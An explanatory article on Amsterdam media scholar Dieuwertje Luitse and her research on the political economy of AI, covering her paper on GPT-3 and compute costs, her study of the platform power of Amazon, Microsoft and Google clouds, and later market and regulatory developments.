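# Dieuwertje Luitse and her research on the infrastructures and political economy of AI

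## Luitse's career and the ideas behind her research

Dieuwertje Luitse is a media scholar in a humanities faculty at the University of Amsterdam. She studies the political economy of artificial intelligence, meaning who owns, pays for, controls and profits from AI, and how this shapes the technology. Her three main studies cover large language models (neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate language), the cloud AI services sold by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and competitions in which teams build models to analyse medical images. Much of her evidence comes from documents that companies and research groups publish online, such as product pages, manuals, contest rules and rankings.

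In June 2026, her University of Amsterdam staff profile, *D.M.R. (Dieuwertje) Luitse*, still listed her as a PhD candidate at the Amsterdam School for Cultural Analysis and a member of the Department of Media Studies.

### Training and career

The profile doesn't list her degrees, but her name is in the author list of Masters of Media, the blog of the university's master's students in new media. According to Live Forever Club's listing *Masters of Media*, Geert Lovink started the blog in September 2006 as part of a course he taught, and about a hundred students in the New Media and Digital Culture master's programme write for it, along with some recent graduates. She therefore probably studied in that programme or a closely related one. This isn't certain, because the author list also includes teachers, such as Lovink, and gives no year or degree for anyone.

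The earliest publication that the University of Amsterdam lists for Luitse is *The great Transformer* (2021), an article on large language models in the journal Big Data & Society. She wrote it with Wiebke Denkena, who is not a co-author of anything else on the list.

By 2022 Luitse had turned to studying AI in medicine. That year she and two Amsterdam professors, Tobias Blanke and Thomas Poell, presented a paper on medical imaging competitions to the Association of Internet Researchers. It grew into a journal article, *AI competitions as infrastructures of power in medical imaging* (Luitse, Blanke and Poell, 2025), which was accepted in February 2024 and printed in a 2025 issue. Its contributor note describes her as a PhD candidate "in Data Bodies", the name of her doctoral project. Luitse uses the term for how medical datasets, models and infrastructures together construct the patients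 about whom decisions are made. She presented a conference paper on the idea, *Data bodies* (Luitse, 2024), in Amsterdam in July 2024.

The project belongs to a wider university programme, the research priority area on AI for Health Decision-Making, which brings together researchers from computer science, medicine, law and the humanities. The programme also funded the competitions article. Her work on language models and cloud companies is somewhat separate from this health research. Her author page at Internet Policy Review, the journal that published the cloud study, lists AI in healthcare first, with "computational infrastructures" and the history of AI systems as a further interest. The cloud study is therefore best read as work outside the thesis. The competitions article belongs to both lines of work, because its subject is medical and it deals with who runs the infrastructure.

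One publication fits neither. In 2023 Luitse was second author, with Daniël Jurg and three other colleagues, of the chapter *Post-Authentic Engagement with Alternative Political Commentary on YouTube and Twitch* in the edited book *Cultures of Authenticity*. The chapter is about online political culture rather than data centres or hospital scans, although YouTube and Twitch are also platforms.

The cloud study, *Platform power in AI* (Luitse, 2024), followed in June 2024. Luitse, its only author, traced how the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google built up their AI services between 2017 and 2021. A year later, she announced on the social network Bluesky that the article had won the 2025 Article Award of the Amsterdam School for Cultural Analysis. The award comes from her own research school, so it is stronger evidence of her standing in Amsterdam than of how the wider field received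 the argument.

### Collaborators and public work

Blanke is University Professor of Artificial Intelligence and Humanities and is also affiliated with the university's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation. Poell is Professor of Data, Culture and Institutions and co-author of two books on platforms, *The Platform Society* and *Platforms and Cultural Production*. His influence is clear in Luitse's vocabulary, and he was one of four guest editors of the special issue in which her cloud study appeared. Both men have co-written work with Luitse. Her university profile does not list her supervisors.

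With Anna Schjøtt Hansen, also of the University of Amsterdam, Luitse studies how people test machine-learning models and who decides what counts as a good result. The two wrote a conference paper on the subject in 2024 and organised a conference called "The Politics of Machine Learning Evaluation". The conference led to a collection of articles of the same name in the journal Digital Society, which they edit with Blanke. Its first papers, by Alexander Campolo and Allison Jerzak, were out by May 2025, and that June Luitse and Schjøtt Hansen presented the collection at the médialab, a research centre in Paris.

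Of Luitse's collaborators, Fernando van der Vlist, who also lists a University of Amsterdam address, does the work closest to hers on clouds. *Big AI* (van der Vlist, 2024), his study of the same three companies, describes their clouds as the backbone of AI's development into an industry. Luitse joined him and four others for a conference panel, *The Political Economy of AI as Platform* (van der Vlist, Helmond and colleagues, 2024). In June 2025 she and van der Vlist spoke in Siegen, Germany, about technography, a method of reading product pages, manuals and company announcements to work out how a system operates and whom it serves.

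She also works with people who build and use medical AI. In *Assessing the documentation of publicly available medical image and signal datasets*, Galanty, Luitse and colleagues (2024) examined how well dataset makers document their datasets and what this means for bias. Poell and Blanke took part, but most of the team came from informatics and from departments of the Amsterdam university hospital, including intensive care, cardiology and radiology. Luitse presented this work in Nijmegen in May 2025, and five days later she spoke at an expert meeting in Amsterdam about the effects of AI in clinical practice.

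At the university, she helps organise the Critical AI Seminar Series, which the Critical Data and AI research group hosts. Researchers in the critical AI tradition think that work on AI ethics too often stops at faults in single components, such as a biased dataset, and they want to study the social practices and power relations that produced those components. The 2025/26 programme had four talks. Louise Amoore and Alexander Campolo gave the first, an online session on "reading machine learning", on 12 November 2025. The other speakers on the programme were Fabian Offert, Helene Ratner with Nanna Thylstrup, and Thao Phan.

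Luitse's university profile and her Bluesky posts from May to November 2025 don't mention existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the posts she announces talks, articles and the award, and shares other people's research, such as a study of how Google's AI answers treated Dutch parties before an election, though sharing a post is weak evidence of a view. In notes to both the cloud study and the competitions article, she limits "AI" to "narrow" deep-learning systems, which learn to do particular tasks, so the question of whether some future general system might escape human control falls outside her definition.

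In the cloud study, Luitse concludes that her findings strengthen the case for regulatory intervention by authorities such as the US Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission. She warns that an authority that looks only at a single application such as ChatGPT may overlook the infrastructure underneath it, which the same few companies run for many applications.

### The basic concepts

That warning rests on several ideas from media studies and neighbouring fields, the broadest of which is the political economy of AI. Reviewing earlier research, Luitse gives three reasons why power over AI is concentrated in a few technology companies: they hold vast amounts of valuable data, they can afford to hire and keep skilled researchers, and they own much of the computing hardware, especially graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once.

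In a 2020 paper, Ahmed and Wahed gave the name "compute divide" to the gap between the few organisations that can afford large-scale computing for AI and the rest. Luitse and colleagues count large technology companies and a small set of elite universities, such as Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, among those few. A research group without the chips can't train models comparable to theirs, so it can't easily repeat their work or try expensive ideas of its own. The few end up setting the standards by which everyone else measures progress.

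A shortage of chips doesn't fully explain why customers stay tied to cloud providers. If it did, a customer with enough money could buy computing power wherever it was cheapest and have no further ties to the seller. Luitse's cloud study tries, in part, to explain why this doesn't happen, using the idea of a platform.

Luitse uses the word "platform" for a digital system on which outside parties build, trade or compete under rules set by its operator. Amazon's cloud is a platform in this sense because other firms build their software on it. So is Kaggle, a Google-owned site that hosts AI competitions. Both operators provide storage, computing power and tools and decide how outsiders may use them, but leave most of the work to the outsiders.

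A platform lets outsiders in and governs them through its boundary resources, which are its interfaces, software tools, documentation and terms. The typical example is an API, an interface through which one program uses another. Suppose a small firm wants its app to translate messages. It can send each message to a cloud company's API and get the translation back, without building or understanding a translation model. The API also fixes what the firm may send, what it gets back and what it pays. The firm can't use the API to find out why the model mistranslates a certain dialect, because the API gives access only to the model's output. Luitse's studies return repeatedly to how the same interface lets an operator both help outsiders and control them. Outsiders usually accept the control because the interface does help them.

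The central term is infrastructural power, which generally means the ability to shape what others can do by running the systems they must use. Luitse uses two versions of it that are not interchangeable.

In the cloud study, Luitse adapts the concept of infrastructural power from Laleh Khalili, who used it in 2018 to analyse the US Army Corps of Engineers in the Arabian Peninsula. Luitse applies it to cloud companies, defining it as their ability to bind together computing infrastructure, developers' habits, ways of talking about AI and rules of use, with the strategic aim of reproducing and enforcing capitalist relations. "Capitalist relations" here roughly means an order in which a few companies own the equipment needed for production and others depend on them to make anything.

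The competitions article takes its idea of power from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. He saw power more as a way some actions "structure the field of other possible actions" than as something a person owns, so it can work without anyone giving an order. Luitse and colleagues look for this power in standards, the agreed rules for how to produce something, which make certain kinds of work easy and others difficult or impossible. They use Foucault's word "microphysics" for the many small mechanisms involved. In a competition, these might be a required file format or the formula for scoring a model's answers.

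A town with only one sports hall shows the difference. The floor has lines for basketball but not badminton, and the hall can only be booked in one-hour slots. No rule forbids badminton, yet after a few years the town has a lively basketball club and hardly any badminton players. This is power in Foucault's sense, whether the manager planned it or just bought the cheaper floor. Now suppose that a company runs the hall, also sells the kit and the coaching, and gives the good evenings to clubs that buy all three. The hall still shapes what people play, but the company now uses it to strengthen its own position, and this is the version of power Luitse takes from Khalili.

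The two definitions overlap a good deal. In the cloud study, too, Luitse calls this power relational and dispersed, and both papers examine how an operator sets the conditions under which other people work. The definitions differ over purpose, which changes what a researcher has to prove. Under the definition from Khalili, a researcher must show both that developers depend on Amazon's tools and that Amazon arranged the tools to strengthen its own position. The second is hard to establish from outside a company. The definition from Foucault requires less proof and covers more cases. It fits Grand Challenge, the second competition platform in the medical study, which a research group at the Radboud University Medical Centre set up for other researchers. A profit motive would be an odd starting point for explaining that platform.

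The broader definition of power may cover too much. Textbooks and road signs also structure what people can do, and few would call their makers powerful on that ground alone. Luitse and her co-authors partly avoid this problem by asking more narrowly who can afford to host a competition, who picks the measure of success, and whose patients are in the data. People can check the answers to these questions whichever definition of power they prefer.

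## The 2021 paper on large language models, with Wiebke Denkena

Before her research on cloud computing and competitions, Luitse wrote *The great Transformer* (2021) with Wiebke Denkena. They examine who can afford to build large language models and on what terms everyone else may use them. Their main example is GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. They treat such models as infrastructure for AI research and development because other people build on them.

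Luitse and Denkena begin their argument with the Transformer, the design behind most large language models, which Google introduced in 2017. They date the race for ever bigger models from then. Bigger models need more computing power, which the large technology companies own, so this development suits those companies' business and gives them still more power. A company that has trained a very large model can charge others for using it. OpenAI did this with GPT-3 through a paid API and an exclusive licence to Microsoft, and Luitse and Denkena ask whether such deals lead to monopoly and dependency.

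Luitse and Denkena wrote the paper soon after a public dispute about large language models. In December 2020 Google fired Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its AI ethics team. Luitse and Denkena attribute the firing to critical research on language models, but Google said she had resigned. The case set off an argument about how much influence companies have over AI research, including research on their own products.

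### Why the Transformer led to larger models

Most earlier language systems were recurrent neural networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a running summary, a list of numbers, at each word. Each update needs the summary from the previous word, so the network has to process the words in order. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and more chips can't break up the sequence. Chips can still process separate texts in parallel, but memory limits how many when the texts are long, as the Google team pointed out in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer.

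The Transformer compares words with one another directly instead of keeping a running summary. It represents each word as a list of numbers and adds information about the word's position. At each layer of the network, every word's numbers then become a weighted average of information from other words, a step researchers call self-attention. The comparisons within a layer don't depend on one another, and a training text is complete from the start, so chips can work on all its positions at once. When the model generates text, it still produces one word at a time, because each new word depends on the ones before it.

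The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A passage of 2,048 positions has about 4.2 million pairs, and doubling its length quadruples that number. This matters less in very large models. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), a paper on planning a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), found that other layers would take up most of the computing.

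Training on many chips at once made huge models possible, and the gains from size gave people a reason to pay for them. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-3, which works in much the same way, had 175 billion and was trained on 570 gigabytes. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) records a workshop whose participants found it remarkable that scale alone had brought new abilities, such as picking up a task from a few examples. One of them compared the effort to a particle accelerator experiment. Luitse and Denkena's claim that the Transformer started the race therefore needs a second cause, because without the gains from size, a design that trains well on many chips would mostly have saved people time.

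### The computing behind GPT-3

A standard estimate of the number of operations needed to train a model is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is there because, for each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the network makes a prediction, and in about four more operations when the training procedure works out how to correct it. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reports 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens.

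6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ operations

The table of models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) has almost the same figure, 3.14 × 10²³.

A university laboratory with eight good data-centre chips in 2020 would have needed about 42 years to train GPT-3, assuming each chip managed 30 trillion operations a second in practice, a plausible speed for the time. With 1,000 chips it would have needed four months. Either way, the work comes to some 2.9 million chip-hours, or about $4.4 million at an assumed rent of $1.50 per chip-hour, for one run in which nothing goes wrong. The Gradient's *AI Democratization in the Era of GPT-3* put the minimum at hundreds of thousands of dollars, which looks too low on these assumptions. By comparison, the first Transformer set a translation record after twelve hours on eight older chips, or 96 chip-hours.

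The laboratory could still do research on language models. The same eight chips could train the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 in a little under four months and the smallest version in eleven days. But the compute divide kept the laboratory from training its own copy of the largest version to check what OpenAI reported.

The 2022 plan with its million GPU hours came from BigScience, an international research collaboration that used a French public supercomputer and released a model of GPT-3's size that year. By pooling resources, a public project could build such a model two years after GPT-3, though an ordinary department still couldn't do it alone.

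### How GPT-3 became a product

Even a free copy of GPT-3 would have been of little use to most people. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 350 gigabytes, more than ten times what a 32-gigabyte chip can hold. The Gradient noted that nobody could easily move it off the machines that had trained it. Instead of releasing the model, OpenAI let a few outsiders try it through an API and planned to charge for access later.

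According to Wikipedia, Microsoft announced its exclusive licence to GPT-3 on 22 September 2020. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before. GeekWire reported that other companies could keep using the API, but only Microsoft would get GPT-3's code. Microsoft could therefore study the model and build it into its own products, while everyone else saw only its output.

These facts are on record, but monopolisation and dependency are inferences from them, which Luitse and Denkena present as questions that the deals raise. To show dependency, one would need evidence that customers couldn't switch to another supplier at a bearable cost. Monopolisation would require evidence that rivals couldn't enter the market, or that OpenAI could raise its prices without losing customers. The exclusive licence proves neither, because it kept competitors away from one model but left them free to build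 another.

The inference was reasonable in 2021, and others made a similar one. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Stanford researchers warned of market concentration and expected the gap between private and open models to stay large, because training needs so much data and computing. Later authors have tended to build on Luitse and Denkena's argument without testing it again. Luitse cites the paper in her cloud study when describing how outside developers come to depend on cloud platforms, and van der Vlist and colleagues cite it, among other works, in their 2024 panel for the claim that very large models favour large companies.

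### Burkhardt and Rieder on prompting

In *Foundation models are platform models* (2024), published in the same journal, Marcus Burkhardt and Bernhard Rieder start from how people use "foundation models", very large models that learn from broad data and can then do many different tasks. People direct them mainly by prompting, which usually means writing an instruction in ordinary language. Burkhardt and Rieder argue that prompting makes a model programmable and therefore turns it into a platform. A lawyer can use it to summarise contracts and a developer can build a tutoring app on it, and neither has to train a model.

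Rieder explained the economics further in his part of the panel by van der Vlist and colleagues. Cloud companies used to need a separate model, with its own data and experts, for each common task, such as detecting fraud or moderating comments. A single foundation model might do all of this, so its enormous initial cost could pay off across many markets. Rieder calls the result a "universal service platform". He doubts that success is guaranteed, because companies may still have to do much of the old work for each field, such as licensing data and checking facts. He gives the example of Google's Gemini, which drew some soldiers as people of colour when users asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943.

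Luitse and Denkena, like Burkhardt and Rieder, conclude that large technology companies are gaining power, but different developments would weaken each pair's argument. Luitse and Denkena's argument depends on scarcity, since few companies can sell access to a leading model if few can train one. Good models that anyone can download would weaken it. Burkhardt and Rieder also point to the providers' close contact with users and to lock-in, neither of which free models would automatically remove. But prompting may make it easier to leave a supplier, because an instruction in plain English will often work on a competitor's model with small changes, whereas software that depends on one provider's special tools is harder to move.

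### The argument since 2021

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) describes how Microsoft's exclusive arrangement with OpenAI ended in stages. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2023 and gave up that position in January 2025, but a separate clause on the API stayed in force until 27 April 2026. On that day Microsoft (2026) announced new terms. It keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner and a major shareholder, and it will receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

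Microsoft earned about $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in a single quarter, nearly 11% of its revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). Microsoft also depends on OpenAI, which the 2021 paper did not stress. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reported an analysis of Microsoft's filings that traced about 70% of its AI revenue to OpenAI.

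Models whose parameters can be downloaded are a bigger problem for the argument. Meta's LLaMA appeared in 2023, and its version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on many tests (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026, *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*). If each parameter is stored in four bits, a common way to shrink a model with some loss of quality, that version needs about 6.5 gigabytes, compared with GPT-3's 350, and fits on a laptop. It also needs less than a tenth of the computing for each word it generates. Within three years, much of what OpenAI had rented out through its API could run on a computer that people already owned.

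The best downloadable models today are Chinese and only some months behind the leading models. Prices have also fallen steeply, probably in part because several cloud companies can host the same open model and compete for customers. A customer unhappy with one provider in 2026 can switch to another, which GPT-3's first customers could hardly do.

Training the most advanced models has become more expensive, however. *LLeMpower* (2024) gives an estimate of $100 million for GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3, more than twenty times the $4.4 million figure above. 24matins reported that OpenAI has since planned to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, although that would cover running models as well as training them. Developers also learned to use computing power differently. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and its later Chinchilla only 70 billion, but Chinchilla was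 trained on about four times as much text, so the two took almost the same computing power to train. Smaller models of this kind are cheaper to use, but training them is still expensive.

Luitse and Denkena's account of who can train a leading model has therefore held up better than their worry about who can get access to one. The two are still connected, because although nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded, its maker can decide not to publish the next one.

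Lee and colleagues looked for another kind of dependency, among people who run models on their own machines. They studied llama.cpp, free software that Georgi Gerganov began in March 2023 to run LLaMA on ordinary computers. They sorted 7,681 accepted code changes by the part of the program affected and by the contributor's employer, and read them alongside company statements. By March 2026 the software could run 104 families of models. Of the underlying designs, 36 came from Chinese companies, 20 from academic institutions and 18 from large American technology companies, so users have many suppliers to choose from.

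Control over the software has become more concentrated. Individual contributors made about 65% of the changes in the early months and about 30% by 2026. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, now makes roughly half the changes to a component that should work with any maker's chips, and some of its additions work only with Nvidia chips. In February 2026 Gerganov and the core team became employees of Hugging Face, the company that runs the main site for sharing open models and whose investors include Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Lee and colleagues conclude that running models locally "raises the floor of participation without necessarily raising its ceiling".

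Their evidence has the same kind of gap as that in the 2021 paper. It identifies companies that could steer how people use open models, but it includes no case of Hugging Face shutting out a model or a competitor. Anyone can also copy the code and develop it separately, though a separate version would need people to keep adding new models. The companies that make the models rarely help with this work, and the median company contributed no changes to the code that runs its own models.

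Luitse returned to the technical history in 2025 with a conference abstract for the Society for the History of Technology. The University of Amsterdam lists it as "From CCN-based Learning to Sequence Modelling". "CCN" is probably a typo for CNN (convolutional neural network), the design that dominated image recognition before the Transformer. The subtitle refers to the "shifting epistemic operations" of neural networks, which suggests she was now less concerned with who can pay for the newer design than with how it changes the way these systems produce knowledge.

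## The 2024 study of Amazon, Microsoft and Google as AI cloud providers

*Platform power in AI* examines the services that developers rent to build their own AI systems, a much larger set than the single model GPT-3's customers depended on. Luitse asked how Amazon, Microsoft and Google had built up these services and what control they gained in the process. Earlier research had mostly traced the companies' power to their data, money and chips. Luitse argues that it also comes from how they tie chips and software together.

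### The evidence from old product pages

Cloud companies keep rewriting their product pages, so Luitse recovered older versions from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. Her material starts in January 2017, the year Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a shift to an "AI first" world. It stops in April 2021, before models like GPT-3 came to dominate discussion of AI.

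Her appendices list 927 pages of press releases and 4,410 archived copies of seven product pages, which she examined at monthly intervals. She also searched four company blogs for posts on AI and read ten industry reports, including some from McKinsey and Gartner. She used the product pages to build timelines of when each service appeared and what it was for, then read the documents closely for signs of strategy.

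Luitse calls this method evolutionary platform technography. She took technography from the media scholar Taina Bucher and added the historical part.

### The cloud stack

Luitse sorts the services into three layers, which together make up the cloud stack.

| Layer | What the customer rents | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure as a service | Chips, storage and networks | Inferentia and Trainium chips | Nvidia and Intel chips | TPU chips |
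| Platform as a service | Tools for building and running models | SageMaker | Azure Machine Learning | AI Platform, later Vertex AI |
| AI as a service | Finished models, through an API | Rekognition (images) | Cognitive Services | Vision API |

Customers can use services at any layer. A bank with its own machine-learning team might rent only chips, while a web shop that wants to filter out offensive photographs can send its images to a finished model instead of training one.

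### Vertical integration

In a vertically integrated business, one company owns several stages of production. Google's AI researchers needed hardware better suited to neural networks, so the company designed its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). It also optimised TensorFlow, its free software for building neural networks, to run on the chip. Developers could use fast hardware without buying it, with software that already worked on it. But they could rent TPUs only through Google Cloud, so developers whose programs ran best on TPUs had a reason to stay there.

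Amazon followed with Inferentia in 2019, for running trained models, and Trainium in 2020, for training them. One sentence in the paper swaps the two. Developers use both chips through Amazon's own software. Microsoft fits this part of the argument less well, because it still relied on chips from Nvidia and Intel in those years.

One layer up, all three companies sell a complete set of tools for machine learning. Amazon's SageMaker had 23 components by April 2021, covering everything from labelling data to monitoring a model in use, and Google's equivalent had 14. A team that uses such a package avoids the tedious task of making tools from different suppliers work together, but the provider manages each stage of the work and sets its standards. Luitse expects this to produce lock-in, where leaving a supplier costs so much that customers stay.

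However, some of the SageMaker components Luitse lists make it easier for customers to leave Amazon. Developers could bring their own algorithms, test models on their own computers and connect SageMaker to Kubernetes, free software for running applications on almost anyone's servers. Luitse doesn't weigh these options against those that make leaving harder.

### One developer on SageMaker

Suppose a developer at a small car insurer wants an application that sorts photographs of damaged cars by the severity of the damage. She uploads 200,000 photographs, about a terabyte in all, to Amazon's storage service. At this point she can still leave Amazon cheaply. If it charged nine cents per gigabyte to transfer data out, moving the whole collection would cost about $90.

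Next she uses a SageMaker tool called Ground Truth to hire people to label the photographs. She owns the labels, and a short script can convert them for use elsewhere. She then trains a model with TensorFlow. If she trains it on ordinary Nvidia chips, she can copy the finished model and run it on another cloud, but if she adapts her code to Trainium because it is cheaper, she will have to redo that part when she moves.

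Switching to another cloud becomes expensive once the application is running. She uses one SageMaker tool to deploy the model, another to watch for falling accuracy and a third to retrain it every month on new photographs. She writes all the connecting code for Amazon's interfaces and links it to the access rules and billing the insurer has set up there. No other cloud can run that code unchanged. If two developers, each paid $8,000 a month, needed three months to rebuild and test it, the move would cost $48,000, more than 500 times the fee for the photographs.

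The figures are invented, but they illustrate why Luitse looks beyond chips. In the example, leaving is hard mainly because of the connections between services, while the model itself is easy to move. Lock-in also depends on the customer's choices, since a developer who had rented only storage and Nvidia chips, and connected them with free software, could leave in days.

### Services for particular industries

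The second mechanism is complementary innovation, a term from business research for the products that outside firms build on a platform's core technology. Luitse finds that the cloud companies encourage this by recombining their existing technology into services for particular industries. Amazon's Comprehend Medical and Google's Healthcare Natural Language API, for example, analyse medical text. A hospital that uses one gets a model already trained on health data, which it might not have been able to train itself, but the cloud company decides what the model can do and sets the terms of use.

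Amazon offered factories Monitron, which looks for signs that a machine is about to fail and uses technology from Amazon's own warehouses. Microsoft aimed a set of tools called Azure Percept at retailers. Luitse concludes that the companies set the conditions for AI in these industries through such services.

Launching a service doesn't prove that much, since Microsoft retired Azure Percept in March 2023 and Amazon closed Monitron to new customers in October 2024. In the 2024 conference panel by van der Vlist and colleagues, where Luitse also presented the cloud study, Rieder said that each specialised service needs its own data and experts, which is a reason to expect such setbacks. He also expects AI to lead to several kinds of platform, with different effects on who holds power.

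Luitse says this mechanism also includes the way cloud companies connect new AI services to their other businesses. Amazon's Augmented AI, for example, sends a model's predictions to people for checking. The customer can use its own employees, an outside firm or workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Amazon promoted the service as a step towards responsible AI. Luitse objects that researchers have long criticised the marketplace for exploiting its workers, and that Amazon has defined ethics to suit itself by selling their labour as an ethical safeguard.

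Luitse makes a related complaint about Google's What-If Tool, which helps developers check a model for unfair results. She writes that customers can reach such tools only through the company's infrastructure. This is overstated, because Google also published the What-If Tool as open-source code. Her objection to Mechanical Turk is stronger, because it concerns how the workers are treated and would apply even if anyone could use the service.

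### Abstraction

Abstraction means hiding complicated operations behind a simple command. Luitse accepts that computing couldn't do without it, but she argues that cloud companies also gain power from it.

Her clearest example is Microsoft's Machine Learning Designer, in which customers build a model by dragging boxes around a screen. This lets people who can't program create a working model, but they can't change the code inside the boxes and have to run the model on Microsoft's cloud. Customers who use a finished model through an API have even less control, because they can't inspect or alter it at all.

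AutoML (automated machine learning) hides most of the remaining work from the customer, who supplies examples while the service designs, trains and tests a model. Google's version let customers send new data to the finished model through an API but gave them little information about how the service had built it.

How much control a customer loses by using AutoML depends on what it would have done otherwise. An experienced team gives up choices it used to make. A shop without programmers has no such choices to lose, because it would probably have had no model otherwise. Luitse's other concern matters more for the shop, which may start using a system without understanding the risks or being able to check for bias.

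Automation may be possible without hiding so much from customers. Amazon advertised its automatic tool, SageMaker Autopilot, as giving customers "full visibility" into their models. Luitse repeats that description in her list of components but doesn't examine whether it was true.

### How far the evidence goes

Product documents are good evidence of what a company sells. Van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari point out in *Big AI* that developers rely on technical documentation to do their work, so errors in it would soon cause trouble. The documents are much weaker evidence of why a company designed a service as it did, and they don't record how customers used it.

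Luitse concedes much of this, calling the material self-serving and writing that the details of control probably lie in contracts and terms of service. She usually says that the companies "attempt" to exercise power, which is about as much as her sources support. She is less careful in her conclusion, where she writes that they actively set the conditions for AI in healthcare, manufacturing and retail. For the cost of switching, she relies on a report from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, and has no data of her own on customers who tried to leave.

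The main difficulty is that the same product pages fit more than one explanation. Amazon may have integrated its tools to keep customers from leaving, because customers wanted tools that work together, or for both reasons. Internal planning documents could help settle the motive. Whether customers are locked in is a separate question, and the best evidence would be figures on how many leave after a price rise.

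*Big AI*, by van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari, describes Google's and Amazon's custom chips as a response to Nvidia, which controlled over 80% of the world market for GPUs. On this reading, the cloud companies also developed the chips to escape Nvidia's power over them as a supplier.

In other respects the two studies complement each other. Luitse followed selected services over four years, whereas van der Vlist and his co-authors examined everything the three companies were selling in January 2023. They found 852 products and services, of which 86 were in the AI and machine-learning category. They also searched the documentation of all the products and found AI mentioned far more widely, in 49% of Google's, 37% of Microsoft's and 9% of Amazon's. In the online marketplaces where other firms sell software for the three clouds, they counted about 79,000 offerings.

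They also looked at money, including the free cloud credits that all three companies give to start-ups. These credits are a plausible cause of lock-in that Luitse leaves out of her account of the technology. A start-up can build its product on Azure for free and start paying only once switching providers has become expensive.

The two studies largely agree, but both depend on what the same companies publish about themselves, so each only partly confirms the other. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, look more closely at the people who use the services. They cite Luitse for the idea that providers use the terms of access to shape what others can do, and apply this idea to twelve projects that evaluated AI in Africa.

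One of these projects, IrokoBench, tests models in African languages. Its team had to combine computing from five short-term sources, each with its own application. The South African company Lelapa AI trained and tested a model on free Microsoft credits, and Adan and colleagues rate its independence as only partial. They rate the independence of SAfriSenti, another South African project, as high. It had no outside funding and used university hardware and machines rented from Amazon and Google. In these cases, renting from a large cloud company reduced independence less than relying on credits that the company could withdraw.

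Adan and colleagues' findings are useful evidence of how dependency works, but they don't test Luitse's argument. Adan and colleagues point out that the link they find between controlling infrastructure and being independent follows partly from their definitions. Twelve projects are also too few for a statistical result.

### Market shares and regulation since the study

Luitse writes that the three companies hold 68% of the world cloud market, a figure from the market research firm Synergy. Synergy's newer totals are almost the same. CRN's *Global Cloud Market Share Q4 2025; Google Grows, AWS’ Lead Narrows* reports 68% for the end of 2025, and its *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) reports 67% for the second quarter of 2026.

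But TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reports Synergy's individual market shares for the end of 2025 as 28% for Amazon, 21% for Microsoft and 14% for Google. These add up to 63%, so the higher totals probably refer to a narrower market. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) is a safer guide to change over time. It shows the three companies' combined share rising from 61% in the third quarter of 2023 to 63% two years later, while quarterly spending grew from $68 billion to $107 billion.

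Amazon has lost ground to Microsoft and Google. It held over 32% of the market in 2021, when Luitse's data end, according to Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market* (2025). Newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips are growing fast. The best known, CoreWeave, now earns more than $1.5 billion a quarter, though that is just over 1% of the market. These figures cover all cloud spending, from websites to payroll systems, so they are only a rough guide to who controls AI.

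Luitse warns regulators not to study single applications, such as Google's medical language model Med-PaLM, in isolation. A regulator could test whether Med-PaLM's answers are accurate and still not learn whether a hospital that builds on it can move to another provider. Luitse supports intervention by the US Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission but doesn't propose a particular remedy. Possible remedies include breaking up the companies, which would address their ownership of the whole stack, and common technical standards, which would make it easier for customers to leave.

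The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to remove obstacles to switching and phases out the fees they charge for it. Without those fees, the insurer's developer would save the $90 for moving her photographs, but she would still have to rebuild most of the code around her model.

Van der Vlist and his co-authors discuss a second law, the Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on large "gatekeepers". They argue that the cloud companies have a double role, running both the computing infrastructure and the marketplaces where others sell AI models. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether to treat Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as gatekeepers. These investigations are closer to what Luitse asked for than a review of one chatbot would be.

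European governments also worry that the three companies are American. Speakers at a session of the Internet Governance Forum discussed what dependence on these clouds means for national security and data protection, according to Digital Watch's summary, *Day 0 Event #270 Everything in the Cloud* (2025). Anke Sikkema, of the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, presented a policy that seeks more digital autonomy while keeping the country open to the world. The EU plans to expand its own computing, including five "AI Gigafactories" and perhaps three times as much data-centre capacity by 2030, according to the online series Voila Seminars.

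New European data centres could reduce dependence on American companies without reducing lock-in. If a European provider sold its own chips, tools and models as one package, the insurer's developer could find it just as hard to leave.

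## Research on competitions, datasets and evaluation in medical AI

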